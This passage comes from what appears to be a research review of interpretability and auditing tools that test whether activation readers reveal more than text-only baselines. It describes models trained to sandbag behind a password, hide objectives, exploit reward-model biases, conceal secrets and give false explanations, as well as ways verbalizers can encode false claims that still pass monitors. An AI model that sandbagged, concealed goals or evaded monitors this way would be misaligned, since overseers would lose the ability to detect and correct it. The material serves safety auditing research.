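The phrases in the first and third rows are identical, but an oracle that detected the missing fact should have answered them differently. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never named what was missing. A probe trained on the same activations would have been a useful check. If the probe could distinguish the two puzzles, the oracle would be at fault; otherwise, the model may not have registered at those words that a fact was missing.

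A second test used backtracking, where a reasoning model stops and reconsiders, often with the word "Wait". The researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to backtrack, but left the tokens the oracle read unchanged. In one example, the model had checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers changed this to a check of only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from one about algebraic identities to one about doubts over the result "beyond the last digit".

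The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, gave the same answer as before in 5, and gave a new but wrong answer in 2. In all eight correct updates, it repeated a word from just before the tokens it had read. These updates don't prove that the oracle was only recovering text, because a model's real reason for backtracking is often written nearby. But they can't be evidence that it did more than recover text, because the edit changed the nearby text along with the reason.

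Keeping the probed tokens fixed is only a partial control, because their activations also reflect earlier text. An oracle can give different answers for identical tokens by recovering that text. To rule this out, a test needs a baseline that receives all the text the target model received.

### Removing what a text reader can answer

Jakkli and colleagues also collected about 2,300 points where the model backtracked or changed its approach and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason at about 10% of them. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%.

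This filter depends on the language model used as the reader, so a stronger one might have removed more answers. Some of the remaining answers may also be lucky guesses, since the researchers asked three questions at each point and tried three choices of tokens. Running the oracle on activations from an unrelated problem would show how often it is right by luck. In a separate comparison, a language model got none of 181 cases right when given only the probed tokens, and 51 right when also given the user's prompt.

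In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied the same idea to training. They thought the questions in Pan and colleagues' data encouraged oracles to recover text or guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part, such as which method the model will try next. The answer was not supposed to be clear from the first part's text, but it could plausibly be recovered from that part's activations.

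They also built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes secret words, missing information, backtracking and sycophancy. Replacing the old questions with the new ones raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Three further changes raised it to 0.435: using activations from five neighbouring layers, training on the model's own reasoning, and injecting the activations more strongly. Answers also became more specific, though the specificity score only rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

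The new oracle's gains over the old one don't show that it is better than a model that reads the text. Early in the project, the researchers trained a model on the same task using the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote because they did not trust it enough to present it as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would be no better than a text reader at monitoring, though they could still show what a particular activation contains. The team also trained oracles on Ivanova and colleagues' reasoning tasks, where the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

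### Running the oracle without activations

If an oracle answers just as well without activations, its answers come from its own weights and the question. Jakkli and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen models, which know facts about topics censored in China but often deny them. The oracle is a further-trained copy of Qwen, so it could know the same facts. Across three topics with three tests each, it detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and seven of nine without them. An ordinary Qwen model reading the transcript detected it in five. Nine cases are too few to rank the methods, but they give no sign that the activations helped. The researchers suspect that training the oracle partly undid Qwen's censorship.

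In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It mostly predicted "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The correct answer may still have been among its other likely predictions, but the researchers did not check.

The sycophancy test used 20 prompts, half with a hint about which answer the user preferred. The model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle's AUROC for detecting the hint's influence was 0.60 when it had activations from the whole response. A probe scored 0.77, but it was tested on its training examples, so it may have memorised them. A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes the oracles as at or near chance on all three tasks where recovering text can't help.

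The oracles did better on some other tests. They chose the right explanation for a backtrack from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the probed tokens. With 15 questions, that difference is about three answers. The oracles were also better at predicting the next and previous words of the reasoning. In both tests, the activations reflected earlier text that the language model didn't have, so recovered text could explain the oracles' lead.

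### Two ways to underrate an oracle

Bauer and colleagues point out that some poor results come from how researchers score oracles. Their original Qwen oracle usually answers "No" to yes-or-no questions. On a sycophancy task, its accuracy was at chance (0.50), but comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

They suggest this explains the poor sycophancy result in Jakkli and colleagues' post. But the post already reports AUROC, so switching from accuracy can't be the whole explanation. An AUROC calculated from bare "Yes" and "No" answers would still miss the signal in the probabilities.

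The second error is giving the oracle too few activations. Its explanations of why a model was about to backtrack averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. With 20 tokens it matched Qwen3-8B given the full text, and with 50 it did better. This is one of the few cases where an oracle beat a model that had the full text, but that model was fairly small and had no special training.

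Asking repeatedly also helps identify unreliable answers. On a secret-word task, the oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. Of the words that appeared in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced such a word. Agreement can't show where an answer came from, though, since an oracle could repeat the same guess ten times.

### Scoring a description by reconstruction

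Oracles need questions with known answers for training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the target:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs.
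2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting that average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

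The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first train both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer thus starts out imitating another model's guesses about the text.

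In the paper's checks on finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two models were probably not relying on exact wording. Many specific claims about the text were false, and more training did not make false claims rarer. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a passage's theme rather than its details, or when they recurred across several tokens. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five tests they used to track the NLA's progress. Those tests can therefore compare NLAs with each other, but they can't show that an NLA reveals more than the text does.

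Their work on evaluation awareness comes closer to this. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned being tested. The rate on ordinary coding sessions was 4%. But benchmark questions are recognisable, so the verbalizer could have identified them from their text. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but it also changed the text.

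The researchers also added a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The rate rose or fell accordingly, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned being tested. This is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it, and found none even at tokens next to those statements.

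### An audit with an NLA

The researchers also used the NLA to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had learned to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

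Agents with the NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented research almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited some knowledge of the invented research. It could have added that knowledge to its descriptions, as Li and colleagues' verbalizers did when they named facts their target had never learned. One reason to doubt this is that an NLA trained on a later layer, which presumably inherited the same knowledge, did not mention reward models. Running the successful NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku would be a more direct test. Knowledge from either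 the verbalizer or the activations would be useful to an auditor, since the verbalizer's knowledge came from the audited model. But only knowledge read from the activations would show that the model was using it when it wrote the recipe.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a replication that tested how much the starting guesses matter. One natural language autoencoder (NLA) started from ordinary guesses about the text and another from deliberately implausible ones. After training, their reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, although a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

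A few accurate words may be enough for a good score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a natural language autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions. A description can therefore get much of its score by quoting the end of the passage, regardless of what else it contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

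In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's descriptions, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

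In small artificial settings where the truth was known, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. For example, if a verbalizer always writes "silver" when the text says "gold", the reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap. Paraphrasing would not expose this, because the paraphrase would still say "silver". Dingeto exposed the codes with a second reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. With this reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation test would miss such a code, although nobody has shown that their NLAs use one.

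More training can also improve reconstruction while making descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book or the method behind a maths answer. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but rewarding them for a short period at the end made the descriptions more accurate with less loss of detail.

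Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's age group or native language, or a book's period, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. The descriptions therefore made the information easier for a small model to use, but that information was also in the text.

Another of their tests concerns the model's behaviour instead of the text. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, the NLA's description has to show whether the mark caused the mistake. They find the correct label by removing the mark and asking again, and the two groups of questions are equally difficult. Neither further training nor a better NLA improved the score. The activations may contain little about what the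 model would have done otherwise, which would fit the failure of all three tools in *Would this change your answer?* There, NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly said that the edited part caused it only 0.6% of the time.

### Making the recovered text visible

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use text inversion as the method itself. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction. A user can then read the text each answer is based on.

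On short passages, this method answered 61% of questions correctly using Llama activations, compared with 42% for activation oracles and 49% for the best other verbalizer. The questions were about the passages, so recovering the text improves the score. The same language model answered the questions, judged the answers and supplied the training reward, which may favour the new method.

Its results on clinical notes are more informative about hallucination. Existing verbalizers invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases, while the new method did so in 10%. It found the real name only 3% of the time, no better than the others' 1–9%. It invented fewer names because it left the name out when the reconstruction didn't contain it. Since the method can only answer from text, it would also be a strong baseline for any verbalizer that is supposed to reveal more.

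### Changing the model and keeping the prompt

If researchers alter the target model but not its prompt, recovered text can't explain why a verbalizer's answers change. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations at increasing strengths. At a low strength, the model's reply was nearly the same as before, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual in it, but the oracle's answers mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". This is clear evidence that the oracle used information absent from the text, though the test covered only one concept. The researchers suggest that training a model organism may shift its activations in a similar way, which would explain why oracles do better on model organisms than on ordinary reasoning.

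In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's at the same token of the same prompt, and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The prompts never mentioned the secret word, and the most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the text was identical for all 20 secret words.

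The descriptions named the secret word for most of the trained models. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers counted how often each model's descriptions mentioned the other models' words. Most words appeared far more often for the right model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared for nearly all of them. On a Qwen model, further training on activation differences raised the rate of correct mentions for seven unfamiliar secrets from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. On a Gemma model, the rate of correct mentions rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

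In another test, on three models trained to give harmful advice, an AI agent using NLA descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what the training had changed. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, but it was limited to five prompts. Activation oracles scored 3.18, and an existing method that also analyses activation differences scored 3.55.

A verbalizer's failure to report something is harder to interpret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models with secret words, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own model's secret. For models that had learned to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Probes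 could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The oracles trained on a model with the same secret had seen it throughout training, so they may have learned to ignore it. Training an oracle on the model under investigation can therefore make it worse at finding that model's secret.

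## Do internal tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

In the secret-word tests, the researcher already knows that there is a word to look for. An *auditing game* removes that hint. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group, the auditors, has to work out what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the auditors' report. If some auditors have internal tools and others have only the model's inputs and outputs, the difference in their success measures what the tools add.

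### Two games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for the hidden objective of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later audited the same model with a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

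The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, but the game can't show how much the SAEs helped, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data. The data may have mattered more, since the NLA added nothing in the later audit once AI agents could search the training documents.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including innocent models. A red team submitted five models, two of which sandbagged, underperforming on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging. These figures are probably exaggerated, because the rules required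 at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an innocent model.

| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
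| Yew | Innocent copy of a small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It was also suspicious of Yew, although Yew was a copy of its trusted reference model.

The probes did better than the transcripts on Cedar. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the reference model across many tests, even though the red team had trained Cedar to imitate that model's outputs. In a later analysis, the scores were also higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the password restored its full ability, even among equally correct answers. This is good evidence that the activations contained information missing from the transcripts, although the password also changed the prompt.

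The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. The red team had guessed that double negatives would set off deception probes, and they did on both Baobab and Oak. A poor choice of comparison data also made Maple look suspicious. On Oak, the probes scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. White-box access was therefore more informative than transcripts for one of the two sandbaggers, but the probes still gave false alarms.

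After the game, the researchers tried SAEs on the two sandbaggers. The descriptions of some of the most active features mentioned programming errors or hedging, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model was about refusing an unethical request, although that model had refused nothing. An auditor who saw only the sandbaggers' features would not have known that a model that isn't sandbagging can have equally suspicious ones.

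The most useful technique did not require interpreting activations. In the second phase, the blue team trained every model except Yew on a single correct answer from a test and measured how much each model's score rose. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its mind about it. The team would probably have caught Oak too if it had not run out of time, since the same training later raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, including Baobab by 10 points on difficult science questions, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

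### Three models with secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced the human auditors with a small language model and told it what kind of secret to look for. Their target models had three kinds of secret: a word the model hints at, the user's gender, and an instruction encoded in the prompt. The auditor had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. The tests of activation oracles also include these three kinds of secret.

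The baseline auditor saw only a prompt and the model's response. Other auditors also received the output of a white-box tool, such as the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to activations from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. On ordinary prompts, where the responses could contain clues, both tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

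A tool might help simply by drawing the auditor's attention to important words in the conversation. To test this, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, before it had learned any secret. The results did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instruction, some of which the original model could already decode. The benefit therefore came mostly from what the target model had learned, rather than from pointing out important words.

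The ranking changed when the prompts asked for the secret directly. A refusal contains no clue, so the baseline had little evidence to guess from. Black-box elicitation, which changes how the researchers prompt the model or sample from it, then revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also beat the baseline, but by less. Almost every method failed on the secret word, so the paper's conclusion that black-box techniques did best in all settings is not very meaningful for that one. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools often failed because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations don't contain it.

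An earlier draft of the paper made white-box tools look much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models for the word and the gender on a few hundred examples each, nearly all related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. When they retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated chat examples as secret-related ones, much of the white-box success on the word disappeared. Reading the original model would not have exposed this problem, because the bias came from the training.

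The corrected comparison still gives each auditor only one exchange. Someone who could keep talking to the word model might work out the secret from its hints, without any special technique. Zhong and colleagues limit the number of questions in Pando for a similar reason.

### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, but AI agents can. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that tests models through hundreds of parallel conversations found seven of ten implanted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to compare tools on a much larger set of models.

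The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of answers that reveal nothing or, for stronger training, those examples plus penalties for confessing. Combining these methods produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

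The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had | Successful audits |
|---|---|
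| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Results of standard test conversations by another agent (Petri) | 30.9% |
| One of three black-box sampling tools, used on its own | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the same three tools, with another language model writing varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from transcripts and had the simpler training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for transcripts.

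Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers tuned the tools. They used 12 models, all with the simpler training against confession, and the reported results include those models. The best black-box tools also had an advantage, because a second language model wrote their inputs and the agent could tell it what to look for. The SAEs, logit lens and oracles read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

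The success of the best black-box tool also depended on the type of training. It found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0% and each of the four groups contains 14 models, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. The tool has the model continue plain text, a format close to the training documents. On the hardest group, which combined transcripts with the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

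Auditors may also have missed some behaviours because the models rarely showed them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the untrained Qwen3-14B. However, these were not the Llama models in the main AuditBench results.

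A later tool did better by training the model to describe its learned behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours into nearly 600 copies of Llama, then trained one small set of additional weights that makes any of these copies report what it has learned. In their AuditBench comparison, agents with this adapter succeeded in 59% of audits, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. However, the AuditBench paper gives 58.0% for its best black-box tool, so the adapter's real lead may be very small.

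The adapter changes the model's weights, so it is a white-box method, but its output is ordinary text. On a replica of the reward-model exploiter, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, including one that the replica had learned without direct training. The unmodified replica revealed only two. Even with the adapter, the replica's answers never included the objective behind these behaviours. On the two sandbaggers from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of the adapter's answers mentioned some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. An auditor with one suspicious model and no comparison group could therefore easily mistake a false report for a true one.

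### Why useful evidence didn't always help

The auditing agent, Haiku 4.5, did not always ignore tools that didn't help, although an ideal auditor would. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's audits, and they identified three causes.

One problem was that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of audits where it had the text-continuation tool but no second model to write the inputs, it never used the tool. For some document-trained models, the outputs reliably revealed the hidden behaviours when a second model wrote the inputs, but without that help the agent succeeded on these models only about 15% of the time.

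Tools also led the agent away from questions that would have worked. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and often pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, it found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because the steered models often produced false confessions to faults they didn't have.

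Even when the agent had relevant evidence, it sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described another model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

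In other cases, the evidence led directly to the answer. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits. SAE features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, which raised the number to eight. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. The SAE gave a useful lead, but so did the model's own text once a second language model had written better prompts. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. On models with the simpler training, the agent rarely discovered the flattery without tools, but one black-box tool helped it succeed in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

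### What finetuning leaves in the activations

White-box tools have a clearer advantage when an auditor also has the model from before the suspicious training. Kempf and colleagues compared two models by their answers, but an auditor with both sets of weights can compare their activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, unrelated to what the models had learned. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

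d_j = average over passages of (h_j after finetuning − h_j before)

where h_j is the activation vector at that position in a middle layer. They then translated d_j into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscopes. They also added it to the finetuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and the steered model began to write about cakes.

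An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to try to identify what 33 models had learned. The models had been trained on false facts, harmful advice, secret words or a preference for cats. With the activation results and five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. With the activation results alone, it did so for 82%. An agent without the activation results identified the subject for only 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions and had the models' normal answers to the same 20 prompts used for steering. When graded on details, the agent with activation results and five questions scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without activation results.

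These are some of the largest gains for internal tools in any auditing study, but the black-box agent used only simple prompting. Of the 33 models, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents. AuditBench's best black-box tool later found more than 80% of behaviours in models trained this way. That tool might not have done as well here, because the models and tasks were different, but it would have been a stronger baseline.

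The size of the gain also depends on the training data. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking a little, even before it has read anything relevant. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the learned bias by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activation along d_j with the corresponding part from the original model at each token. This made the finetuned models worse at predicting their training documents. It made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the bias was a form of overfitting.

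Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the bias. One unrelated document for every ten about the false facts already made a clear difference, and with equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the small Llama model. The researchers found few or no readable traces of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Their method may therefore be useful for spotting a narrow addition to a model's training, but less useful for finding a trait that emerged from broad training.

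### One behaviour, many training methods

Minder and colleagues' remedy did not work reliably in a later study. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking, to prefer Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. If a tool found the behaviour more easily in one version than in another, it was then unlikely to be because that version showed it more often.

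Activation oracles' success still varied widely between training methods, and the method that made one behaviour easiest for them to read was often not the one that made another easiest. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of the training examples mattered much less than the choice of method, so the variation was not just noise from training.

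Two training methods usually made the behaviour hard for oracles to identify. In one, the researchers taught the model the behaviour during its original training by changing part of the preference data. Oracles identified the behaviour in these models about 11% of the time. In the other, a fresh model learned only from the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. Average accuracy was 41.1% on the directly trained models and 16.3% on the models that learned from their answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second group saw only ordinary answers, not the artificial examples that had left traces in the directly trained models.

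The researchers also checked that the behaviours were not obvious without internal access. A language model that read sample answers almost never identified them, and the researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents, whose behaviour it sometimes identified. But the sample answers came from prompts that avoided the subject of the behaviour. An auditor who chatted with a model about dinner might soon notice its preference for Italian food. The check ensures that the samples didn't reveal the behaviours, but it is not a black-box audit that can be compared with the oracles.

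The models had about a billion parameters and their behaviours were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to harmful behaviours. The variation is still a problem for any benchmark that uses a single training method. If oracles find a behaviour in one version of a model but miss it in another that behaves the same way, their success rate depends on the training method as well as on the oracles.

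### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* gives a reason why tools that succeed on planted behaviours failed to predict natural ones. Narrow training often adds a concept unrelated to the prompt to the model's activations, so an auditor can find a secret word by listing the active concepts and discarding those already in the conversation. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the conversation. In one example, Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Both the parameter names and the wrong range are in the transcript, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that one caused the other.

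Internal tools could still help by suggesting explanations that an auditor then tests in other ways. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

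*Would this change your answer?* tested whether such a suggestion required access to activations. It took four published cases in which an NLA had helped to explain a behaviour, including the Russian answers, and gave Claude Opus a description of each behaviour without its cause. Opus could guess the NLA's explanation in all four cases. An NLA might still save an auditor time if it picks out the right explanation from several plausible ones. The test began with behaviours that someone had already noticed, so it doesn't cover traits that never show in output, such as a model's unstated belief that it is being tested.

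## What do internal tools add when a model explains itself falsely or not at all?

Output-only baselines should do worse when a model explains itself falsely or not at all. When the text contains the relevant information, the text alone is often enough. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied written reasoning about security vulnerabilities. Its probes used the average activation over the first 256 tokens to predict whether the reasoning included a particular step. Classifiers that read the same text did about as well, and no difference between them and the probes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

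Models often don't mention what influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined reasoning models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the visible answer did not. A baseline that reads the reasoning could still catch those cases, but in a further 11.8% neither text acknowledged the hint. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes can detect this kind of motivated reasoning both before and after the model writes its reasoning, even when the reasoning hides it. Because the hints are in the prompt, a fair comparison would test the probes against a baseline that reads both the prompt and the reasoning.

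Zhong and colleagues tested the expectation more directly in Pando, their benchmark for white-box tools, by training models to explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

### 720 models with hidden rules

Pando's models answer yes-or-no questions about whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Each case has ten fields, five binary and five numeric. For each model, the researchers generated a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. They then trained Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 cases, and kept the trained model only if it followed the tree on more than 95% of new cases.

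A third of the models also learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields the tree doesn't use, and the rest learned only to answer. There were 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of subject, tree size and type of explanation.

In Zhong and colleagues' main example, the model answers "yes" to violating the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. In one case that meets all three conditions, the user is also unauthorised, with a trust score of 22, and the request has a complexity of 85. A model trained to give false explanations answers "yes" and attributes this to the unauthorised user, a complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50. All three are true of this case, so nothing in it contradicts the explanation.

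The auditor sees ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers. For those cases, it may also see either the output of an interpretability tool or the first ten tokens of the model's explanation. GPT-5.1 writes a rule that fits the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cases.

Suppose a new case again has low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90, but the user is authorised and trusted. The model answers "yes". An auditor that believed the false explanation would predict "no", and one that had the true explanation would predict "yes". An auditor with only the ten answers has to choose among many rules that fit them.

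The table shows the percentage of new cases that the auditor predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP (a gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
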